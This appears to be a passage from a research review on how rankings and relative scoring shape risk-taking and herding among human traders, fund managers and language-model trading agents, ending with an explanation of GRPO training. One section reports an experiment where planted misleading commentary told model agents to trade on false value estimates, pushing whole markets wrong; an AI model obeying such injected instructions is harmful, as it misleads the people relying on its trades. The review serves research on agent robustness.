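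Now suppose a prize is split among all the agents who choose correctly, and the other followers copy the leader. With four agents in total, copying earns a follower an average of 20 percent of the prize, whereas following its own signal wins the whole prize 21 percent of the time. With ten agents, copying earns only 8 percent. Subtracting the group's average from each score, by contrast, gives followers a reason to hold part of what the leader holds even when they think the leader is wrong.

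## Evidence from fund managers and laboratory traders

Experiments with people show that a visible ranking can increase risk-taking, mainly among those who are behind, even when nobody's pay depends on rank. In one experiment, seeing what others held seemed to reduce risk-taking. Studies of real fund managers are harder to interpret because a manager's rank affects pay, job security and reputation at once. None of this research shows that people follow the best-informed manager.

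### Seeing a rank when pay doesn't depend on it

Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, ran experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. In the first experiment, 252 professionals divided their money between a safe and a risky asset over eight periods. The safe asset returned 1.5 percent per period. The risky asset returned 3.6 percent on average, and its returns typically deviated from that average by 15.9 percentage points. Participants could borrow to invest up to twice their wealth in the risky asset.

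The professionals played in groups of six. Some saw only their own results, while others also saw an anonymous table of everyone's wealth and rank after each period. Everyone's pay depended only on their own final wealth, so the scoring was absolute whether or not they saw the ranking.

The ranking table made professionals who were behind take more risk. Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues (2021), in *Social Motives and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions*, reused the data and estimated that each step down the ranking added 5.1 percentage points to the share of wealth in the risky asset, a difference of about 25 points between first and last place.

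The table's effect on average risk is less clear. In an early draft based on 204 professionals, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2016) estimated an average increase of 19 points. With 48 more professionals in these two conditions, the estimate fell to 7 points and was no longer statistically significant. The effect of each step in rank hardly changed. In the draft, leaders invested about 95 percent of their wealth in the risky asset with or without the table. Those in the bottom three places invested 116 to 120 percent when they saw the table, about 30 points more than those in the same places who didn't. These results look more like a contest in which only the challenger gambles than like the investment game, which predicts larger positions for everyone.

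Students didn't react to the private ranking. Lindner and colleagues tested whether publicity would affect them by telling some groups in advance that the winner or the loser would be announced to everyone in the room. Pay still depended only on each person's own result. The table shows the estimated share of wealth in the risky asset for 864 students and 330 professionals.

| What participants saw or expected | Students | Professionals |
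|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 74% | 97% |
| Private ranking | 79% | 105% |
| Public announcement of the winner | 91% | not tested |
| Public announcement of the loser | 82% | not tested |
| Private ranking and announcement of the winner | 105% | 96% |
| Private ranking and announcement of the loser | 91% | 101% |

Among professionals, none of the differences is statistically significant. Students took much more risk when they expected the winner to be announced publicly. With both a private ranking and an announcement, students who were behind took more risk than those ahead. Lindner and colleagues conclude that professionals care about rank because it affects their self-image, whereas students care about it only when others can see it.

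Students who saw the ranking took 12 points more risk when the loser would be named, although eliminating the last-place agent should reward caution, at least among equals. But the loser in this experiment was only embarrassed, not eliminated. Participants were also no longer equal after the first period, and someone already in last place has little to lose by gambling.

People with a low rank usually also have less money, so the effects of rank and money are easily confused. Professionals took more risk after losing money even when they saw no ranking, which is why the estimates above adjust for each person's past returns. In *Skill, effort, luck*, Krull, Pelster and Steinorth (2022) found that people ranked third took 17 points more risk than people ranked first when the ranking reflected skill or effort, and that the gap was significantly smaller when it reflected luck. But in a second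 experiment, reported in a revised version of the paper, Krull, Pelster and Steinorth (2024) separated rank from starting money and found that the money mattered more than the explicit rank.

### A change in risk that volatility doesn't reveal

People can also respond to rank by choosing a different kind of risk. In *Rank matters*, Dijk, Holmén and Kirchler (2014) had groups of ten people divide 100 shares among six lotteries in each of twelve periods. All the lotteries had an average payoff of zero. One type lost 15 tokens per share five times out of six and gained 75 otherwise. Another gained 15 five times out of six and lost 75 otherwise. These two types have the same variance.

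Participants who were behind preferred lotteries with a rare large gain, and those ahead preferred lotteries with frequent small gains. Both choices make sense for someone who cares about rank. With one period left, a person who is 5,000 tokens behind can't catch up by choosing a lottery that pays at most 1,500, but the other lottery offers a one-in-six chance of gaining 7,500. A person who is slightly ahead will usually stay ahead by collecting the small gain.

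The pattern appeared when participants saw how they compared with others, but not when they saw only their own results. It was almost identical whether their pay depended on rank or only on their own tokens. Measuring risk by position size or variance would not have revealed it, because participants always held 100 shares and the two lotteries have the same variance.

### When pay depends on rank

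Kirchler and colleagues also ran a tournament, in which the bottom three of each group of six received nothing. The group's combined wealth went to the top three, who received a half, a third and a sixth of it. Average pay was therefore the same as in the other conditions. In the 2016 draft, professionals invested these average shares of their wealth in the risky asset:

| Condition | Professionals | Share in the risky asset |
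|---|---|---|
| Own results only | 48 | 87.8% |
| Ranking visible, pay unaffected | 84 | 104.1% |
| Ranking visible, pay depends on rank | 72 | 110.8% |

Participants took significantly more risk in the tournament than in the first condition, and this held in the published paper's larger sample. As with the unpaid ranking, most of the increase came from participants who were behind. The difference between the paid and unpaid rankings was not significant in the draft. Students who were behind, however, took more risk in the paid tournament but not when they saw an unpaid ranking.

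In the draft, Kirchler and colleagues infer that limiting bonuses may do little to reduce risk-taking if rankings remain visible. Dijk and colleagues conclude that competition for status may explain most behavior in financial tournaments. Both conclusions go somewhat beyond the evidence. Participants in Kirchler and colleagues' tournament both saw their rank and were paid for it, so the experiment measures what pay adds to a ranking that already motivates people. People who were paid by rank but never saw it might have behaved differently.

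Other experiments support the contest theory's prediction that leaders copy challengers. Dijk and colleagues describe one by Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in which two contestants each chose between a safe and a risky strategy. The leader was more likely to play safe when the risky strategy's results were independent for the two players, but might copy the challenger's risky choice when the results were correlated.

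### Effects on market prices

Participants in laboratory markets set the price by trading with one another, so these markets can show whether comparison encourages bubbles, which Espinosa and Touzi's model couldn't. James and Isaac (2000) found that tournament pay led to larger bubbles.

Information about others can have a similar effect without any change in pay. In the experiment reported in *Relative Performance Information in Asset Markets* (Haruvy, 2012), bubbles were larger when traders learned the highest payoff in their market than when they learned the lowest. Haruvy suggests that traders who compare themselves with the top earner may see their own result as a loss and take more risk to recover it. This comparison alone can't establish how much of the difference came from the highest payoff encouraging traders or the lowest restraining them.

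### Seeing what others hold

Gortner and van der Weele (2019), in *Peer effects and risk sharing in experimental asset markets*, showed traders one another's portfolios. They ran 28 markets with 278 participants, nearly always ten per market. Each market had two assets, shares in an ice-cream maker that paid 100 in hot weather and shares in a glove maker that paid 100 in cold weather, and hot and cold were equally likely. Each trader started every period with ten shares of one kind and could remove all risk by trading until they held equal numbers of both. Gortner and van der Weele measured risk as the difference between a trader's two holdings.

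In some markets, traders saw only their own portfolio, while in others they also saw the current portfolios of four peers and what each would earn in either kind of weather. By the tenth and last period, risk was 27 percent lower in the markets where traders saw their peers' portfolios. The often-quoted figure of 36 percent comes from a 2014 draft, *Peer Effects and Risk Sharing in Experimental Asset Markets* (Baghestanian, Gortner and van der Weele), which covered only the first 198 participants.

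Even the smaller figure is uncertain. Gortner and van der Weele hadn't predicted a fall in risk and looked for explanations only after they saw the data. The fall is significant in a regression that follows each market over time, but not in the strictest test, which reduces each market to a single average. For the last five periods, those averages were 3.7 shares with visible portfolios and 4.7 without, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.20). The draft had suggested that seeing peers' portfolios made people more risk-averse in general, but that finding didn't hold up in further sessions.

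Gortner and van der Weele predicted that traders would become more alike when portfolios were visible, and the evidence for this is somewhat stronger. Their measure compares the variation of earnings within a peer group with the group's total variation, so that a general fall in risk doesn't count as similarity. Lower values mean more similar earnings. Over the last five periods, the measure averaged 0.81 with visible portfolios and 0.90 without. All the traders knew exactly what each asset could pay, so they had no reason to copy one another for information. The researchers attribute the similarity to a dislike of earning less than one's peers.

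That dislike doesn't necessarily reduce risk. In their model, a peer group could settle on holding mostly ice-cream shares, because anyone who moved to a safer, balanced portfolio would fall behind if the weather was hot. In the experiment, risk seems to have fallen because traders whose possible earnings differed most from their peers' chose more balanced portfolios in the next period. The market always contained equal numbers of the two assets, so the average portfolio was balanced and moving towards it reduced risk. In the basic investment game, comparison increases risk-taking instead.

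Giving a symbolic star to the top earner in each peer group partly reversed the fall. Risk in the final period was about one share higher than with visible portfolios alone. Most of this difference came from a jump in that period, perhaps because people wanted to win the final round. A star for the lowest earner made no difference, although nearly three-quarters of the participants in that condition said they had tried at least sometimes to avoid last place.

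So the effect of information about rivals depends on what it contains. People who see only wealth and ranks can learn that they are behind but not how their rivals got ahead, so the obvious way to catch up is to take a larger gamble. If they can see their rivals' portfolios, they can also imitate them.

### Tournaments among real funds

Mutual funds compete in an informal tournament each year, because investors put disproportionately more money into the best performers and managers' pay usually grows with the size of the fund. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) studied 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991 and found that those behind at mid-year increased their volatility over the rest of the year more than those ahead. Dijk and colleagues also cite a study by Elton and others (2003), in which poorly performing funds increased risk more if their managers earned incentive fees.

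Busse (2001) used daily instead of monthly returns and did not find the mid-year pattern. Busse attributed the original result to bias in the volatility estimates based on monthly returns. Those estimates are also imprecise, because half a year contains only six monthly returns.

Later work suggests that the response depends on what happens to managers who rank low. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009) found that managers who were behind at mid-year increased risk when their jobs were fairly safe, but reduced it relative to the leaders when the danger of dismissal mattered more than the chance of a bonus. This matches the contrast between competing for a top prize and trying to avoid elimination. A study that averaged over good and bad years could miss both effects.

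Funds that are behind don't always gamble by moving away from the average portfolio, and their distance from the target may matter too. *Delegated Portfolio Management, Benchmarking, and the Effects on Financial Markets* (Igan and Pinheiro, 2015) cites evidence from Shelef (2013) that incentives raise managers' risk-taking on average, but that managers very far below the threshold for a reward take less risk than those closer to it. It also cites Broner, Gelos and Reinhart (2006), who found that funds with below-average returns moved their holdings towards the average portfolio.

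Pension funds in Chile and Colombia have faced a penalty for falling behind their peers. If a fund's return falls below a minimum based on its peers' average, the company that manages it has to make up the shortfall. This rule gives managers a strong reason to hold what their peers hold and, unlike a top prize, little reason to aim for an exceptional result. Raddatz and Schmukler studied the monthly holdings of Chilean pension funds and found the most herding among funds that competed directly with one another. That is consistent with the penalty, but the funds also shared investment regulations and a small domestic market, so the scoring rule can't explain all of their similarity.

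### Do people follow the better informed?

The ranking and portfolio experiments above can't answer this question, because all participants had the same information about the assets. The top-ranked participant had taken more risk at the right time or been luckier, but didn't know more than the others.

Gortner and van der Weele describe an experiment by Oechssler and others (2011) in which some traders had better information about an asset's value. Bubbles were less likely when participants could chat while trading. This suggests that communication can help a market, but prices alone don't show whether the other traders followed the informed ones.

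Rankings could even lead people to copy the less informed trader. Suppose one trader's better information adds 2 percentage points to her annual return, and her returns and a rival's vary independently with a standard deviation of 15 points. She would finish the year ahead only 54 percent of the time, so anyone copying last year's winner would pick the less informed trader nearly half the time. Gortner and van der Weele cite research by Simon and Heimer on social trading sites, where members can see and copy one another's portfolios, which found that the best short-term performers also actively promote their strategies.

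Competition may also make the better-informed manager harder to identify. *Rational Bubbles with Competitive Fund Managers* (Marotta, 2024) models one manager who receives a private signal and another who can only infer it from the price. As more of their pay depends on beating a benchmark, both hold portfolios closer to that benchmark. The uninformed manager can then predict prices better, but investors find it harder to tell the two managers apart. In this model, the pay rule is part of the reason the portfolios are similar, so their similarity doesn't show that one manager is following the other.

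### What carries over to AI agents

The effects of pay are the most likely to carry over to AI agents, because a program that is far behind in a contest for a top prize has the same reason to gamble as a person. This holds only if the agent knows it is behind, can change how much risk it takes, and cares about the reward. People in tournaments behaved broadly as this reasoning predicts, although they also cared about status.

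The effects of an unpaid ranking are much less likely to carry over to AI agents, because they depend on who sees it. Professionals and students played the same game under the same rules, yet a private table changed only the professionals' behavior. A trading program that maximizes its own profit gains nothing by reacting to such a table. A language model might react, because it was trained on text by people who care about winning. But the size of the human effect is no guide to the size of the model's, which only experiments on the models themselves can measure.

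Those experiments also need to separate the effect of rank from the effect of losses. People often take more risk after losing money, and an agent in last place in a trading contest has usually lost money. To do this, experimenters could give agents identical account balances and histories but tell them they hold different ranks.

People in the paid tournaments could see their rank during the game, but an AI system in training can be rewarded for its performance relative to rivals without ever seeing their results. The human experiments didn't test this condition, which is common for AI agents. Under it, an agent can't decide to gamble because it is behind, and self-image and embarrassment can't explain any extra risk it takes. Any effect would have to come from the behavior that the rewards reinforce over many rounds, and laboratory experiments of eight or twelve periods are too short to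 show that.

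## Experiments with language-model agents

No published experiment appears to compare the risks that the same language-model agents take under absolute and then relative scoring. The closest experiments keep the scoring rule fixed and study how agents behave when they know something about their rivals. They provide good evidence that models act alike because they share training and information, but little evidence that models react to one another.

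### Rank and risk in a race game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play companies racing to develop AI. In each round, a company chooses safe development, which moves it forward by 1 step, or unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps and pays slightly more. A race lasts nine rounds on average, and the company in front at the end wins a prize of 100. However, the winner may lose everything it has earned. The chance of this grows with the share of rounds in which it chose unsafe development, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent. Companies that finish behind always keep their small payments.

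The top prize makes a little risk attractive. In a nine-round race between two companies that always play safe, each earns 59. If one plays unsafe just once, it finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, its chance of losing everything is only 10 percent, so it earns about 99 on average.

The table shows how often two small OpenAI models played unsafe in races with three to five companies. In some races, the prompt included a persona, a sentence describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks.

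| Model and persona | In front or tied | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, none | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, cautious | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-5-nano, moderate | 41% | 38% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, bold | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, none | 84% | 85% | 87% |

Without a persona, GPT-5-nano took more risk when it was behind, as people did in an earlier two-player version of the game. With moderate and bold personas, it took more risk when it was ahead. Pham and colleagues suspect that selection explains the reversal, because unsafe play moves a company forward, so the companies in front are often those that have already taken risks.

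The result without a persona is also open to doubt. Companies tied for first place count as leaders, so every company leads in the first round and continues to lead as long as they all play safe. GPT-5-nano usually starts safe, which would lower the leaders' rate of unsafe play even if the model ignored its rank. An experimenter could settle this by assigning ranks at random. To isolate the effect of relative scoring, the experimenter would also need a version of the game that pays every company a fixed amount per step and gives no prize to the leader.

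The persona affected unsafe play far more than rank did. Moving from the most cautious persona to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, while the largest difference between ranks in the table is about 13 points.

Contest theory also predicts more risk-taking when more agents compete for one prize. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. But the payments per round also change with the number of companies, so these figures don't isolate the effect of competition.

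An agent can react to its rank only if it can keep track of the race. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly in only one model, the small, older Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time. Current models probably do better, but researchers running an experiment on rank should check.

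### Telling a model that it is behind

In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) assigned models a status instead of letting them earn it. Each of eight models chose among four ways of giving points to itself and a rival. They then told each model that it was ahead or behind, by a little or a lot, and let it change its choice. Finally, they showed it an invented choice by the rival and let it change again.

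The table shows one set of options. The last column lists the competition weights at which each option is best, calculated with the subtraction rule from the investment games.

| Option | Own points | Rival's points | Lead | Best if the competition weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 | below 0.29 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.29 to 0.80 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 | 0.80 to 0.86 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 | above 0.86 |

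Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B whatever the researchers told them about their standing. They gave up a point to finish ahead, as if they had a moderate competition weight. Llama 4 Maverick went further and chose options that hurt its rival even when they also hurt its own result. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash adjusted their choices to what the rival did.

Every option has a guaranteed payoff, so the experiment doesn't measure risk-taking. Asking a model whether to change its choice may also prompt a change, whatever the model's status. But the results suggest a problem for any comparison of scoring rules. If some models put weight on their lead without being rewarded for it, telling them to maximize their own points may not reduce their competition weight to zero.

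In another experiment with visible standings, Sakib and colleagues entered ten agents in a meme-posting tournament. Two of the top three, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gained points steadily, with an average gain per round more than twice its typical variation. For the two Gemma models in last place, the average gain was about a third of the variation. The Gemma models often chose harmful memes, which both lowered their scores and made their results erratic, so the erratic results don't show that low rank made them gamble.

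Models also differ widely in risk-taking when nobody compares their results. *TRUSTTRADE* (Li, Gonsalves and colleagues, 2026) tested trading agents on Apple, Google and Nvidia shares using prices from early 2024. Large models such as GPT-5 and Grok 4 earned about 30 percent when they could invest all their money, but their accounts fell by about 12 percent from their peaks. Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small Gemini model earned less than 4 percent, with falls of under 2.5 percent. In a contest among such agents, one might take the largest position simply because its model takes more risk even without competition.

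Experiments have not yet settled whether relative scoring makes language-model agents take more risk. The best evidence that rank matters comes from one small model in one game, and selection or the treatment of ties could explain that result.

### Similar trades without any contact

The evidence on similarity is stronger, but it mostly concerns shared-source correlation. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 64 market scenarios. The scenarios differed in the gap between a stock's price and its fundamental value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its five trades.

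They then split each trade into two parts:

trade = λ × (value − price) + remainder

The first part is the model's response to mispricing, and λ measures its strength. Two competent traders will both buy a stock that is clearly too cheap, so Ross and colleagues looked for similarity in the remainders. The remainders were more strongly correlated in pairs of models with higher average scores on general ability tests. Whether the two models came from the same developer made no significant difference.

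This correlation limits how much a group can gain from adding more models. If N models each have a remainder with variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' remainders is ρ, then

variance of the average remainder = (1 − ρ) × σ²/N + ρ × σ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, because the models' individual quirks cancel out, but the second doesn't depend on N and so sets a floor. Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. Using 100 models would reduce the variance to about 0.0002 if they were independent, but only to about 0.0101 at this correlation, so adding models can remove only about half of the variance.

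The link between ability and similarity is less certain than its p-values of 0.001 or lower suggest. Seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs aren't independent and one unusual model could shift the result.

The remainders aren't necessarily mistakes, either, because they include reactions to the price trends and analysts' views that every model saw. More capable models may just react to these more consistently. Averaging five answers also removes some of each model's randomness, so individual trades would be less correlated than the averages.

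No agent in this experiment saw another agent's trades or received a score that depended on them, so the similarity came from what the models had in common.

### When similar trades help and when they hurt

Ross and colleagues also built a simulated market in which copies of one model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The stock's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and each model trader saw a noisy signal of it. The price stayed closer to the true value as the share of model traders rose. Acting alike helped here because the shared signal was accurate.

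Bolder trading also reduced pricing errors. The average error was 1.33 when all the traders used Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which placed the largest orders for a given mispricing, and 2.10 when they all used Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious of the three models tested.

The benefit disappeared when all the agents read the same misleading commentary. In every round, eight comments claimed that the value signal was 25 to 30 percent too high and told the agents to trade on a lower estimate. If the true value is 120 and the price is 100, an agent that believes the comments will estimate the value at between 84 and 96, and sell when it should buy. In markets with only model traders, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders pushed the price in the right direction only 42 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent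 when the commentary was neutral.

Part of this effect may come from obedience, since the comments contained an instruction as well as a false claim. Each simulated market used copies of a single model, so the experiment can't show how much a mixture of models would have helped.

The wider problem is algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that this can make everyone worse off even if the algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives. For example, if three people judge independently and each is right 80 percent of the time, their majority vote is right about 90 percent of the time. If all three switch to one algorithm that is right 85 percent of the time, each person becomes more accurate, but the accuracy of the majority vote falls to 85 percent.

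Using different models may not restore that independence. Ross and colleagues cite a study by Kim and others of more than 350 language models, which found that models agreed on about 60 percent of their wrong answers.

Different models don't act alike in every task, however. In Pham and colleagues' two-player races, the share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Copies of the same model were much more alike. When the researchers sorted the opening rounds of people's and models' races into 11 patterns, people's races included all 11, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fit one of two. In the six-player poker games in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, models kept their own styles when they played against other models, and some of those styles became more different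 from each other.

Similar behavior in the races can also be mistaken for a reaction to a rival. Claude Opus 5's choices closely tracked its opponent's previous move because the opponent was another copy of Claude Opus 5 and both were responding to the same maximum risk. Both copies nearly always played unsafe when that risk was low and safe when it was high.

### A stronger model in a minority game

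Unlike the simulated market, which rewards agents for agreeing on the right value, a minority game rewards the agents on the less crowded side. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) uses a minority game to test whether a stronger model keeps its advantage as more competitors adopt it.

Eleven agents repeatedly chose side A or side B. Those on the side with fewer agents gained a point, and the others lost one. Some agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All saw which side had won each of the last three rounds, but none knew which models their rivals used.

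Chong and colleagues' theory starts with a crowd of weaker agents that leans slightly towards one side. Each weaker agent picks that side with probability 1/2 + ε. Each stronger agent notices the lean and picks the opposite side with probability q. If stronger agents make up a share f of the group, the two tendencies cancel out when

2ε × (1 − f) = (2q − 1) × f

Solving this for f gives a threshold:

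f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

Below the threshold, the side the stronger agents favor is usually the minority side, so they win. Above it, the outcome depends on whether they can avoid one another. In the herding benchmark, they all keep using the same rule, become the majority and lose. In the sharing benchmark, they split up so that the minority side never overfills, and they keep an advantage of 2ε/f, which shrinks as their share grows.

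Chong and colleagues estimated ε at 0.039 from groups with no Pro agents and q at 0.737 from groups with one. These values put the threshold at 0.14, or between one and two agents out of 11. The table shows the Pro agents' advantage, which is their average points per round minus the Flash-Lite agents' average. The benchmark values account for the group's small size.

| Pro agents out of 11 | Measured advantage | Herding benchmark | Sharing benchmark |
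|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

With two or more Pro agents, the results are close to the herding benchmark and far from the sharing one. All-Pro groups lost 0.40 points per agent per round, while all-Flash-Lite groups lost 0.26. Eleven agents tossing coins would lose about 0.25.

The Pro agents herded without seeing one another's choices. They ran the same model on the same history of winning sides, and their choices had a correlation of about 0.24. The Flash-Lite agents' choices were almost uncorrelated.

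The agents may not have been responding to the crowd either, since they opposed its lean only 54 percent of the time. If they had all followed a shared rule unrelated to the crowd, six of them would in theory still have had a disadvantage of 0.28, because six agents out of 11 are a majority whichever side they pick. The result therefore looks more like shared-source correlation than a reaction to competitors.

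Chong and colleagues tried to reduce herding by giving every agent a private random number that it could use to choose a side. The correlation between Pro agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 in groups with two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 in groups with six, but hardly changed in groups with three. The Pro agents didn't regain a clear advantage in any of these groups. Judging from the logs, few agents seem to have used the number like a coin toss. Even if they had, the prompt didn't state the share of stronger agents in the group, and in theory those agents need to randomize more often as their share grows.

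In other experiments, copies of a model have also had trouble making different choices. Chong and colleagues cite work by Ballestero and others, who paired each of 16 models with a copy of itself in games that rewarded the two for choosing differently. The copies made the same choice 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for pairs of people.

The minority game was a small pilot, with one pair of models, one prompt and one to three runs for each kind of group. The +0.11 advantage of a single Pro agent has a standard error of 0.13, so it could be due to chance. The loss with six Pro agents comes from two runs, which gave −0.25 and −0.41. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of using a strong model from the effect of using the same model as others, since six agents running on a weaker model might also have crowded onto one side.

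The game's payoff also differs from relative-performance scoring because an agent's points depend on its rivals' choices but not on how its total compares with theirs. In the game, crowding into any option lowers the payoff, whereas subtracting the group's average from an investor's return gives the investor a reason to hold what the others hold.

There is good evidence that language-model agents act alike when they share a model or misleading information, and some evidence that more capable models act alike even when they come from different developers. None of these experiments shows that relative scoring makes agents act more alike.

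### Following the crowd or an authority

In experiments at the Federal Reserve, language models herded less than people. Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a classic herding experiment with models in place of the original finance professionals. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that the models followed their own private signals in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 percent for people. Information cascades appeared in at most 9 percent of the models' decisions and about 20 percent of people's. The same paper notes that no experiment has yet tested whether agents herd more when markets are under stress.

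When agents follow their own signals in 97 percent of decisions, this can protect the group from a wrong cascade, but it can also keep a well-informed agent from leading, because the others will hardly ever copy it.

Models can be much less independent when the text they read contains a conclusion. Ren and colleagues contrast the Federal Reserve results with Fin-Bias, an experiment in which models largely copied the analyst rating in a report, even when the rating was fake. This may be because a rating is an explicit conclusion, while an earlier trade is only indirect evidence of what the trader knew, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

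Li, Gonsalves and colleagues found a related weakness in their trading agents, which tended to treat all sources as equally reliable. Nineteen people doing the same task relied more on price trends and company fundamentals than on news and sentiment. The researchers' remedy, described in *TRUSTTRADE*, gives more weight to information that several models agree on. This improved the balance between returns and losses in their tests. However, agreement is weaker evidence when the models' errors are correlated, as they were in the market with misleading commentary.

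Showing agents what the majority does had little effect in a year-long simulation of stock trading. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran 32 agents on each of four models. Every ten trading days, an agent learned how many others traded on company fundamentals and how many on price patterns, along with the average profit of the style it wasn't using. It could then switch styles.

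Half of the agents had a prompt that encouraged them to follow the majority. This made a significant difference in only one model, Qwen 2.5 (p = 0.04). A prompt to switch when the other style was earning more also made a significant difference in only one model, GPT-4o-mini (p = 0.04). With 16 such tests in total, these two results near the 5 percent threshold could easily be due to chance. A prompt to avoid accepting losses had a clear effect in all four models. The agents therefore responded more reliably to instructions about their own losses than to instructions about what others were doing or earning. However, the experiment varied the agents' personas and never rewarded them for beating one another.

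The way a ranking is displayed can influence agents' choices. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* reports that agents in one production trading system selected entries just inside a leaderboard's top three 1.75 times as often as those just outside it.

None of these experiments gives one agent better information, tells the others which agent has it, and measures whether they follow that agent. A test would need to vary an agent's label and its accuracy separately. If followers copied any agent labeled an expert, including one that was often wrong, they would be responding to the label rather than to accuracy. If they copied the accurate agent only after seeing its record, that would be evidence that better information can make an agent a leader. Repeating the test under relative scoring would show whether competition strengthens or weakens that influence. So far, the fake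 ratings in Fin-Bias and the misleading commentary in the simulated market have shown that a badly informed source can push a whole group of agents in the same direction.

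## Agents trained by comparison with their peers

The models in the experiments above had already finished training. Developers also compare agents during training, and the effect on risk depends on how they use the comparison. Subtracting the group's average reward from each agent's reward makes learning less noisy but gives agents no reason to beat their peers or gamble. Keeping only the group's best result does reward gambling, because the bad results are discarded.

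### How group relative policy optimization works

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a popular method for training language models to reason. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics problems. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
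2. A checking program or another model gives each answer a reward, often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model to make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. It limits the size of each adjustment and penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier version.

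Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all four answers were right or all four were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimate that this happens in 44 percent of groups of eight answers in a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems.

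An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network of similar size to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation.

### Why subtracting the average creates no rivalry

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that GRPO rewards an answer for being better than other answers to the same prompt, not merely for having a high reward. The average reward of those answers serves only as a baseline that makes the updates less noisy, although the method sounds like relative-performance scoring with a competition weight of 1.

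Each update is an estimate of the gradient, the direction of change that would raise the model's average reward fastest. For each sampled answer, the program takes the direction that would make that answer more likely and multiplies it by the reward. Subtracting a baseline b from every reward changes the average update by

−b × (sum of the changes in all answers' probabilities) = −b × 0 = 0

The sum is zero because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves this in one line.

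For example, suppose a model has a 25 percent chance of answering correctly, and one adjustable number controls that chance. Without a baseline, a right answer raises the number by 0.75 and a wrong one leaves it unchanged, so the average increase is 0.19. With a baseline of 0.25, a right answer raises it by 0.56 and a wrong one by 0.06, so the average is still 0.19. But the standard deviation of the updates falls from 0.32 to 0.22, so the model needs fewer samples to learn the same thing.

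In the investment game, subtracting the group's average score raised risk because the investors disliked swings in their relative scores. An investor who cared only about its own average score would rank its options the same way with or without the subtraction, as long as it couldn't affect its rivals' results. GRPO's baseline likewise doesn't change how a model's options rank, because the update is designed to raise the average reward and contains no penalty for swings.

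The proof works only if the baseline doesn't depend on the answer it is applied to. *OrderGrad* (Parmas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that the baseline may depend on the prompt or on other answers. Answers to a mathematics problem meet this condition because the model writes them separately. Four copies of a trading model in the same market might not meet it, because one copy's trades could reduce the others' profits. If they did, subtracting the group's average would reinforce those trades, and the comparison would create real rivalry among the copies.

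### What GRPO's other adjustments change

GRPO includes each answer in its own group's average, so its baseline isn't fully independent of the answer, but this only makes the average update smaller. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the average update as (G − 1)/G times the true gradient, where G is the number of answers in the group. With four answers, the average update is three quarters of the true gradient, and a higher learning rate can make up the difference.

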